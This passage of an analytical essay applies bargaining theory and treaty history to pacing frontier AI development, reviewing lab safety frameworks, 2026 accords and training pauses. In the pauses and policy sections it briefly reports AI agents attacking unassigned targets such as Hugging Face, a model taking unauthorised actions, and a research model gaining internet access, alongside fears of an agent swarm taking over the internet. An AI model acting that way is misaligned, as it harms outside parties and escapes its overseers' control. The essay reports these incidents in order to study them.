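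Harstad gives formulas for how many members the threat of a short treaty can support. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit rises from 3 to 12 if clean technology costs 1.1 times as much as using less energy, on the model's scale. If it costs three times as much, the limit stays at 3, because countries rely less on investment and so lose less when investment falls. In a very large treaty, the other members might not wait for a single missing country, in which case the threat would not be credible.

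The method also depends on how long the technology takes to build. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a clean technology that countries can build quickly and find that the hold-up problem no longer matters if the technology is cheap enough, so large treaties become impossible again. This is a reason to doubt that the method would work for AI, because a firm can change its software or move its chips to other work much faster than a country can rebuild its power grid.

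Nobody knows what the right limits will be decades from now, which is a reason for shorter terms. Harstad suggests keeping the existing limits in force while the parties negotiate new ones, so that members can respond to new information without a date when all limits expire. A fixed end date would also help whichever member had grown most, as with Finke's five-year limits.

### Paying a state not to build

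None of these models has a member that becomes much stronger than the others. The political scientist William Spaniel studies that case in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019). In his model, a state could build nuclear weapons and then demand more from its rival, but the rival can first offer it enough that building them is no longer worth the cost.

Suppose A and B divide 10 a year and their discount factor is 0.8. B gets 2 without weapons. If it builds them, it can demand 6 from next year on. Let $h$ be that later share and $k$ the one-time cost of building. An offer of $x$ a year deters B if

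$$\frac{x}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ x-k+\frac{\delta h}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad x\ \ge\ h-\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,k .$$

If the weapons cost 4, B needs 5 a year to agree not to build them, which leaves A with 5 a year, worth 25 in total. If A offered only 2 and let B build them, A would get 8 this year and 4 a year after that, worth 24. Both sides do better with the deal, because B doesn't have to spend 4 on weapons whose only use is to change the division.

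A has a reason to keep paying because B can still build weapons. B would not gain by taking the money and building anyway, because the extra 1 a year the weapons would bring is worth no more than they cost.

| Cost of building | Yearly share that deters B | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | Offers 2 and lets B build |
| 4 | 5 | Pays B not to build |
| 12 | 3 | Pays B not to build |
| 16 or more | 2 | Pays nothing extra |

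In this example, A pays when building costs B between 3.2 and 16. Above that range, B's threat to build isn't credible, so A can ignore it. Below it, the deal saves so little that A prefers to keep its advantage for one more year. If A could credibly threaten to attack before the weapons were ready, it might not have to offer as much.

The state making concessions may still withdraw. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, when the limit was 3.67%. Iran's ability to resume its programme had not been enough to keep the United States in the deal. Spaniel's argument holds only if the state making concessions believes it would lose more than it gained by stopping them.

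A would have to offer B more to forgo a more capable AI system than to forgo nuclear weapons, because the AI system would bring in paying customers and a warhead earns nothing. If that revenue covers the cost of building the system, $k$ is zero or negative, and B won't accept less than it could demand after building. A's only reason to offer that much would be to avoid the danger of the system itself. Better algorithms also make a given capability cheaper to reach each year, which raises the amount A must offer. An AI developer could also keep growing and ask for more each time, whereas nuclear weapons shift power only once in this model.

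### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It set the following limits for the three largest navies.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total battleship tonnage | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Total aircraft carrier tonnage | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Largest battleship allowed | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |

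The ratio was 5:5:3 for both kinds of ship. The members also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. They believed an attacking fleet needed to be one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times as large at 60%. The difference came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

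The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 didn't limit the total tonnage of cruisers, so the navies began competing to build them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers. It allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. To make the 60% limit acceptable to Japan, the United States agreed to delay building its last three heavy cruisers. Japan would have about 72% of the American heavy cruiser tonnage until 1936, after which its share would fall to 60%.

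Japan got its best terms first, and they were due to get worse at about the time it could leave. That was the wrong order for keeping Japan in the treaties. In the repaired schedule for A and B, the party that might leave gets more as time passes. The United States had also built less than the treaties allowed, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American one than the ratios implied, but in March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limits.

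In talks later that year, Japan demanded the same upper limit for every navy. The United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty ended for all its members on 31 December 1936.

Measured in ships, Japan probably did worse by leaving than it would have by staying, so its departure doesn't fit well with the idea that a growing power had outgrown its share. The American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and the United States could build far more ships once the limits were gone. In July 1940 alone, Congress authorised an expansion of the navy by about 70%. Historians give several reasons why Japan's leaders left anyway.

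Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) emphasises a struggle within the Japanese navy. One group of officers accepted the limits because Japan couldn't win a building race. Another saw the 60% limit as a danger and an insult, and it gained control after the London treaty. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced out many of the senior officers who had supported the treaties. On this account, the people who decided in 1934 to leave the agreement valued it differently from those who had signed it.

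Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) gives more weight to the Japanese navy's plans for a race. The navy intended to build battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed and expected the United States to need years to match them. Its planners were counting on a temporary lead, much like a country considering breaking out of an AI agreement.

Emily Goldman argues in *Sunken Treaties* (1994) that the naval limits depended on a wider political settlement in the Pacific. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. By then, the understanding about China that had made the ratio tolerable no longer existed.

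These accounts overlap, but they imply different remedies. If Japan left mainly because it expected to gain from new ships, earlier limits on their design or a better ratio might have helped. If the main cause was a change in who controlled the navy, a better ratio offered in 1934 would probably have come too late. Asada's account seems to explain the timing best, because Japan's industrial disadvantage was about the same when it signed as when it left. But without the break over China, the officers who opposed the treaty would have had a weaker case.

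An AI treaty would share some of these weaknesses. A new government or chief executive may not value an agreement as the last one did. Limits on one kind of capability also push competition into others, as the battleship limits did with cruisers, and a cap on computing power would give developers more reason to improve their algorithms. A treaty that fixes the parties' relative strength leaves little room to compensate one of them, because every ship that made Japan feel safer made the United States feel less safe. Money or market access would be easier to adjust.

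In other ways the naval powers had an easier task. A battleship took years to build, usually in a shipyard that foreign observers could find, so two years' notice of withdrawal gave the others time to respond. The pause in Gan's main example is shorter than two years. If an AI developer could overtake its rivals within months of leaving an agreement, two years' notice would protect them only if the developer remained bound by the limits until the notice period ended.

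### The Montreal Protocol

The countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol knew that some of its members would grow much faster than others. In 1987 industrial countries used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India used little, but hundreds of millions of their people would soon be able to afford refrigerators. If those two countries had stayed out, their growth could have cancelled out much of the other countries' cuts in CFC use.

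Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person therefore got ten extra years to comply with the protocol. Barrett stresses that they still had to reach the same end point as rich countries. Kyoto, by contrast, put no limit on developing countries' emissions. In one later year, China added more coal-fired generating capacity than Britain's entire electricity system had.

Extra time alone didn't persuade China and India to join. In 1990 the members created a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett reports that countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007.

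The protocol also banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Such threats are often not credible, because a trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. This one was credible because of what economists call leakage, meaning that if members stopped making CFCs while non-members continued, production would move abroad. Barrett argues that the ban protected both the members' own industries and the ozone layer, so members had good reason to carry out the threat. They never had to do so. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the members hinted at restricting its trade, and that worked too.

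Barrett points out that trade sanctions can make countries cut pollution even if they have no interest in doing so, which isn't necessarily fair. Paying developing countries' costs of complying helped make the threat of sanctions fair. In an AI agreement, a threat to cut off chips or markets would probably also be easier to defend if the coalition had first offered to cover the costs of complying.

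Members could change the Montreal Protocol's terms without a new treaty. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 the members had agreed that those countries would stop almost all production by 1996 and that developing countries would follow by 2010. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits for everyone, and no country has to ratify the change. Since 1990 such a vote has also needed a majority among developing countries and another among the rest, so neither group can impose terms on the other. Barrett counts seven adjustments and amendments by 1998. The protocol's cuts are permanent, whereas Kyoto's first targets covered only five years.

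Kyoto's penalties were much weaker. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could insist on a generous one, or it could fail to comply again. An AI company that used too much computing power this year and promised to use less next year would face the same kind of penalty. Montreal's trade ban worked better because other countries would carry it out.

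The protocol's duties on a growing member became stricter over time, and the member received money as those duties became expensive. This resembles the arrangement in which B accepts more inspections as it grows and A pays for them. The fund was also usefully limited to the costs of complying, so it didn't reward countries for how much damage they could do.

It is uncertain how much of this success came from the treaty's design. Barrett concedes that conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly by causing skin cancer, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were in the best position to sell the replacements, so they stood to profit from the change. Developers of frontier AI have no comparable substitute to sell. They might lose their customers if they offered a safer but less capable system, and many may not accept that the danger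 is large.

Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs than with AI, because CFCs can be measured in the air and nothing similar would reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that somebody was producing a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The protocol's trade ban carries over only partly to AI. MIRI's proposed ban on AI services from non-members follows the same logic and could put pressure on a country that needs foreign customers. But when China and India joined the protocol, they were behind the leading CFC producers and needed access to the members' markets and technology. The United States, which had the largest chemical industry, already wanted the treaty. The protocol is therefore good evidence that payments and trade threats can bring in a growing country that is still behind the leaders. We can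 learn much less from it about how to keep a leader in an agreement once it no longer needs what the other members can give or withhold.

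## Have AI safety commitments survived changes in competitive position?

No treaty like the Montreal Protocol limits what AI developers may build, but since 2023 the leading developers have published rules for themselves. In a safety framework, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises certain safeguards before it trains or releases a model that has them. The company writes these rules, judges its own compliance and can change them at any time. But some companies have also written in a participation constraint by stating when they would stop holding back, usually once a rival has done so.

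### Duties that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate.

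The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2023) ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The second version (OpenAI, 2025) permits the release of more dangerous models with adequate safeguards, and lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that the rival lacks such safeguards, judge that lowering its own wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause is therefore narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, neither could use the other to justify dropping below the other's level of protection, but both could drop almost to the level of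 a careless third company.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework already had a looser clause of this kind in February 2025. The company said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The next revision, in September 2025, made the framework stricter by adding rules on harmful manipulation and extending safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

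On February 24, 2026, Anthropic reversed the default with a complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Both that version and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separate what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

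| Framework | What rivals do | What the company does in response |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | They don't adopt similar rules | It may not adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards but must stay stricter than that rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | One passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards |
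| Anthropic, since February 2026 | None is close, or all that are close can show their systems are safe | It must delay until its own safeguards are good enough |

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic stayed bound unless it could point to a careless rival. Now it has a duty to delay only when it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. This change makes a large difference because AI companies know little about one another's internal work. Suppose several rivals are close, and Anthropic has a 30% chance of being able to show that one of them is careless, a 20% chance of being able to show that all of them are careful, and a 50% chance of being unable to show either. The old rule would bind it 70% of the time and the new one 20%. The new rule is also demanding because it requires evidence about every close rival. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of being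 able to make a strong case for its safety, all four can do so only 41% of the time.

### What Anthropic still promises

In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, so PC Gamer overstated the change when it reported that the company had dropped its explicit references to pausing.

If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would therefore give up a lead for safety, as the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes does when it expects its rival to pace with it afterwards. Anthropic can't promise that its competitors will be careful, but it does promise to do its own part of the pacing.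 If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at this level can make a good case for safety, it will delay until it can too.

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic had this case in mind when it rewrote the policy, and it is perhaps the most likely one. The company says it would still "strongly consider pausing". If it goes ahead partly because other companies' systems are already dangerous, it must publish its comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must both approve.

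Both duties to delay also depend on what counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, progress that used to multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year would have to multiply it by 81. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that the comparison is with past progress. If human researchers alone would now achieve only a factor of 3 and AI restores it to 9, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI but doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that it wants to catch runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. A company can therefore rely far more on AI to do its research than it did a year earlier and still have no duty to delay.

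Anthropic has to publish a new version of the policy no later than the date it takes effect, so it could announce a change to the appendix on the day a rival catches up and act on it that same day. By contrast, Finke wanted a country leaving a treaty to give four months' notice.

One of the recommendations is that a company whose models can automate research should protect them against the most capable thieves, including states. This would make a shared agreement more attractive to join, because companies under a credible common safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their models. Each could then spend less on that part of its security, and would lose that saving if it left.

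### Competition, evidence or law?

Anthropic says it rewrote the commitment because of a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on leading systems. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its commitment before any competitor had forced it to choose between safety and its position, and the original promise was never tested under the conditions it was written for. The timing fits the theory, since a party that expects a promise to become too hard to keep has reason to renegotiate early.

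The evidence on dangerous capabilities was also getting harder to interpret. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A company in that position might sensibly stop relying on fixed thresholds. It might also want to avoid a burdensome duty that was about to apply, and either motive could explain both the revision and its timing.

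In an earlier and smaller case, Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said, plausibly, that short intervals led to rushed tests. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new rule is better or just easier to meet when the company that missed the old deadline also sets the new one.

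Law seems a weaker explanation for the loosening. California has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026, which could discourage ambitious promises. But Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published a new framework to meet Californian and European rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The companies' frameworks also shaped the laws of California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI.

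According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company revised the framework because safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards as models became more capable, and the new version set stronger requirements for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that the new version is better organised and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, competitive pressure could weaken the commitment without OpenAI changing the text.

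After several incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced another revision. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the rules in place by November, which required safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moved from research to staff use and again before release. The revision made the rules stricter even though competition was at least as intense as in 2025, so competition can't be the only cause of changes to these documents.

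### What companies and governments signed or proposed in 2026

Until recently, the head of Anthropic thought that slowing down was out of the question. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei considered it fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. On September 12 he published an essay calling for a slowdown. "Pacing the Frontier" was already the title of a public statement from July, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan with three steps:

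1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators whatever its rivals did. The second step needs government support because parts of it are legally difficult, as the antitrust case over the September slowdown has since shown. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He gave no number for how slow the pace should be.

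He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably over the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, his estimate of the hazard had risen.

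Anthropic's position had changed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. A common speed limit protects whoever is ahead, as the naval ratio of 1922 did, and Amodei argued that companies could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage. Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose companies had more reason to resent a slowdown, responded favourably. Their responses are only weak evidence that the plan didn't serve Anthropic alone, because a favourable response commits a company to almost nothing.

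On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that the accord was described as "morally binding" and leaves open the possibility of later legislation. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. A company that left would therefore risk embarrassment, and perhaps a law requiring what it had promised.

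How serious that second risk is depends on the government. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An accord on those terms doesn't require anyone to give up a lead, so we can learn little from it about whether a party that is ahead would do so.

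The White House also took steps in September towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other. Neither country would have to limit its AI development to take part, so neither would gain much by leaving. The hotline could still help a later agreement, because learning about each other's accidents might bring the two countries' estimates of the danger closer together. However, a government that fears new limits may not report its accidents.

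Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Harstad's explanation for shallow treaties is that they attract more members, but the Paris Call still lacks several of the most important ones.

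On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace the frontier as a whole. Such a law would address the gap in Anthropic's policy, because a careless competitor would have to slow down too. But the details matter. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic was also planning a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

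### Companies that paused alone

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change who leads, according to Quartz (2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Fudan University researchers took this to mean that both the United States and China would have to take part, and saw the proposal as part of a longer effort by Anthropic to position itself on safety.

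Within a few months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work without any such agreement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the first two pauses. OpenAI described another in its November account, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the most recent.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | What led to it |
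|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Two weeks | Concern about attacks by rogue agents |
| Anthropic, disclosed around September 1 | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access |
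| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | Announced on November 30 | Concern that safety measures weren't keeping pace |

The pauses show that companies sometimes stop without a promise from their rivals. OpenAI's pauses are the more informative because, by Karpf's account, it was losing ground to Anthropic when it stopped. A company that cared only about its competitive position would have been especially reluctant to stop then. But OpenAI also had other reasons to stop. Another attack by its agents could have brought lawsuits or new regulation, and it may have needed the time to fix its systems.

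Short pauses reduce profits only slightly, though. In the example used earlier for Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses for two weeks while its rival races earns about 1% less profit from then on than if it had kept going. With a six-month pause, the loss would be about 14%. Real companies may lose more or less, but a pause of days or weeks can't show what they would do if restraint meant losing the lead. The training pauses were also partial, and the first two may have overlapped, which would have reduced both companies' losses.

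By November, Anthropic had more to lose from holding back. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy just before its stock-market debut. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic may lose customers if it holds back new models soon after the debut, and Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he also thinks that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead.

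A pause in releases also differs from a pause in training. If Anthropic keeps improving models that it doesn't sell, it can build the kind of hidden lead that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle tell its rivals how far ahead the unreleased models are. In his September plan, Amodei asks evaluators to check commitments, report incidents and assess alignment, but he doesn't ask them to tell rivals how capable the models have become.

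## When does no agreement satisfy everyone at every date?

Anthropic's promise to give up a lead for safety applies only while it has one. Better terms might persuade a company to promise more, but under some patterns of growth, no terms would satisfy every party at every date. The parties may be able to get more in total by acting separately than by cooperating. Or cooperation may be worth more than conflict at every date, but the party whose relative position is weakening can't receive its share soon enough.

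### When the parties can get more apart

In the running example, A and B share 10 a year, and alone A could earn 3 and B 6. If B came to earn 8 a year alone, its outside option would be worth 40 and A's would still be worth 15. Together they would need 55, and cooperation is worth only 50. If $V(t)$ is the total value of cooperating from date $t$, no division satisfies both parties when

$$D_A(t)+D_B(t)\ >\ V(t).$$

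A schedule, a clause tied to capability or a voting rule can't help, because each of them only divides $V$.

A and B together gain 5 by parting in this case. Other people may lose a great deal, because the 50 counts only what A and B receive. If parting exposes everyone to a disaster, most of that loss falls on people who have no say in the decision.

The agreement can still run until that date. If B could earn 6 alone this year and 8 from next year, sharing this year's 10 gives the two parties 1 more in total than they would earn apart, so they can cooperate for one more year. This assumes that neither can gain by cheating in the final year. If only the fear of losing future cooperation stops the parties from cheating, they have nothing to lose by cheating in a year they know is the last. Both then cheat in that year and, because they expect this, in the year before too.

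The cost of policing an agreement can also make the total too small. From year 2, A and B have 50 to share and could get 45 apart, so they would rather part if inspections together cost them more than 1 a year. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes a military version. A country can pay to deter its rival every year, or it can fight once and, if it wins, stop paying. President Eisenhower seems to have weighed this choice in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Gan's monitored pause similarly ends when monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

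### When payment would come too late

Suppose cooperation is worth more than conflict at every date, but power shifts quickly. Each party can secure a certain amount for itself, whatever the other does, by using force or some other costly move.

| | Now | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| A can secure | 30 | 3 |
| B can secure | 10 | 45 |
| Both together | 40 | 48 |
| Cooperation is worth | 50 | 50 |

There is a surplus of 10 now and 2 next year, so on either date some division of the 50 would satisfy both parties. But A has to decide now whether to trust the division it will get later. Next year B can take 45, which is worth $0.8\times 45=36$ today. Whatever B promises, A can't expect more than the remaining 14, made up of all of this year's 10 and the 5 that B can't take next year, which is worth 4 today. A therefore acts now, because doing so secures 30.

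Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, turns this into a general condition. Let $M_A(t)$ and $M_B(t)$ be the amounts that the parties can secure from date $t$. A acts if

$$M_A(t)\ >\ V-\delta M_B(t+1).$$

Moving $M_A(t)$ to the right and subtracting $M_B(t)$ from both sides gives

$$\delta M_B(t+1)-M_B(t)\ >\ V-M_A(t)-M_B(t).$$

The left side is the discounted rise in what B can secure, and the right side is the current surplus from cooperating. Here the rise is $36-10=26$ and the surplus is 10. In the original running example, B's outside option grew from 24.4 to 28 in a year. The 28 is worth 22.4 when discounted to the earlier date, which makes the rise −2. This was far below the surplus of 10.6, so a payment schedule could keep both parties in the agreement.

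In the earlier cases, the growing party was usually the one to leave. Here B has reason to keep the peace, because it only has to wait. It would settle for a total of 19, which would leave A with 31. But A would have to collect most of its 31 after B had grown. By then B could take 45, and the agreement would let it keep less than 24. B can't commit itself in advance to honoring that, and it can't pay A everything now because this year produces only 10. If B also needed 4 this year to survive, it could promise A only 10 in total.

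Powell finds the same problem in domestic politics. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite loses little by staging a coup during a slump. The poor majority would like to prevent the coup by promising several years of low taxes. But the threat of a coup disappears once the economy recovers, and the majority can then raise taxes again. The elite expects this, so it stages the coup during the slump.

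Patience usually helps cooperation, but here it makes cooperation harder. A can secure the equivalent of 6 a year, while B can secure 2 this year and 9 a year from next year. At a discount factor of 0.4, A waits because B can promise it a total worth 10.7, mostly from the 10 it would receive this year, and A can secure only 10 by acting. At any discount factor above about 0.44, A acts. At 0.9, for example, A can secure 60, while B can promise it only 19.

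Theorems show that sufficiently patient parties can cooperate fully if they face the same situation every year. In that case, what B can secure never rises, so Powell's condition can't hold. When the condition does hold, every equilibrium involves some waste, and no system of threats or reputations will keep the peace. Better inspections won't either, because A and B already agree about all the facts.

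### The peace that a declining state fears

This argument began as an explanation of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides and they could instead split what is at stake. One of his answers was that a rising state can't credibly promise to keep its later demands modest.

In Fearon's model, the rising state, B, makes a demand each period, and the declining state, A, accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the winner of a war keeps all 10 a year and fighting costs each side 10. A would win with a probability of 70% now but only 30% from next year. Fighting now is worth $0.7\times 50-10=25$ to A. Next year it will be worth only 5, so B can then offer A just 1 a year and A will accept. Even if B lets A have all 10 this year, waiting is worth at most $10+0.8\times 5=14$ to A, so A fights now.

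Powell's condition doesn't hold here. B could secure only 25 next year, and if it took no more than that, A could get up to 30 by waiting. The war happens because B makes all the demands and A expects it to demand as much as it can. When Powell's condition holds, conflict follows no matter who makes the offers, but otherwise it depends largely on how the weaker party expects the stronger one to bargain later.

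Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and doesn't have to fear an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on its oil, even though it wouldn't have invaded. This can happen even if neither side misreads the other's motives.

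German leaders in 1914 had a similar fear about Russia, whose army was growing quickly. A stronger Russia could have backed the Slavs in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary without attacking anyone. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint, Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

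A state that wants a preventive war may also avoid firing the first shot. Levy's *Preventive War* cites the view that German leaders wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that it would get the blame.

### Surprise attacks and strategic concessions

Power can also shift because one side moves first. Suppose that A and B are equally strong and that war would destroy a fifth of the 50. If both attack at once, each can expect 20. If a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning to 60%, attacking is worth 24, and a split of 25 each keeps the peace. If surprise raises the chance to 65%, attacking is worth 26 to either side. Together they would need 52, so no split of the 50 satisfies both.

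Only one side can gain the advantage of striking first, so the two would lose by fighting, unlike A and B, who could earn 11 a year apart. Powell treats this advantage as another rapid shift in power, because a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. Fearon adds that repeated dealings don't help if the victim of a first strike doesn't survive to retaliate. But he doubts that the advantage alone has often caused wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in it, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He finds it more plausible that the advantage leaves fewer workable agreements, which makes other problems harder to solve.

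A concession can shift power too, if the thing conceded is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In a later model by Fearon, described by Powell, the states avoid war as long as small concessions change the balance only slightly. The stronger state takes a little at a time, and its rival never finds it worthwhile to fight.

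War becomes possible when a single concession, such as giving up the only mountain pass, sharply raises the other side's chance of winning. Powell shows that this increase has to be large if fighting destroys much of what is at stake. If war destroys a fifth of it, handing over the pass must raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points for war to be possible.

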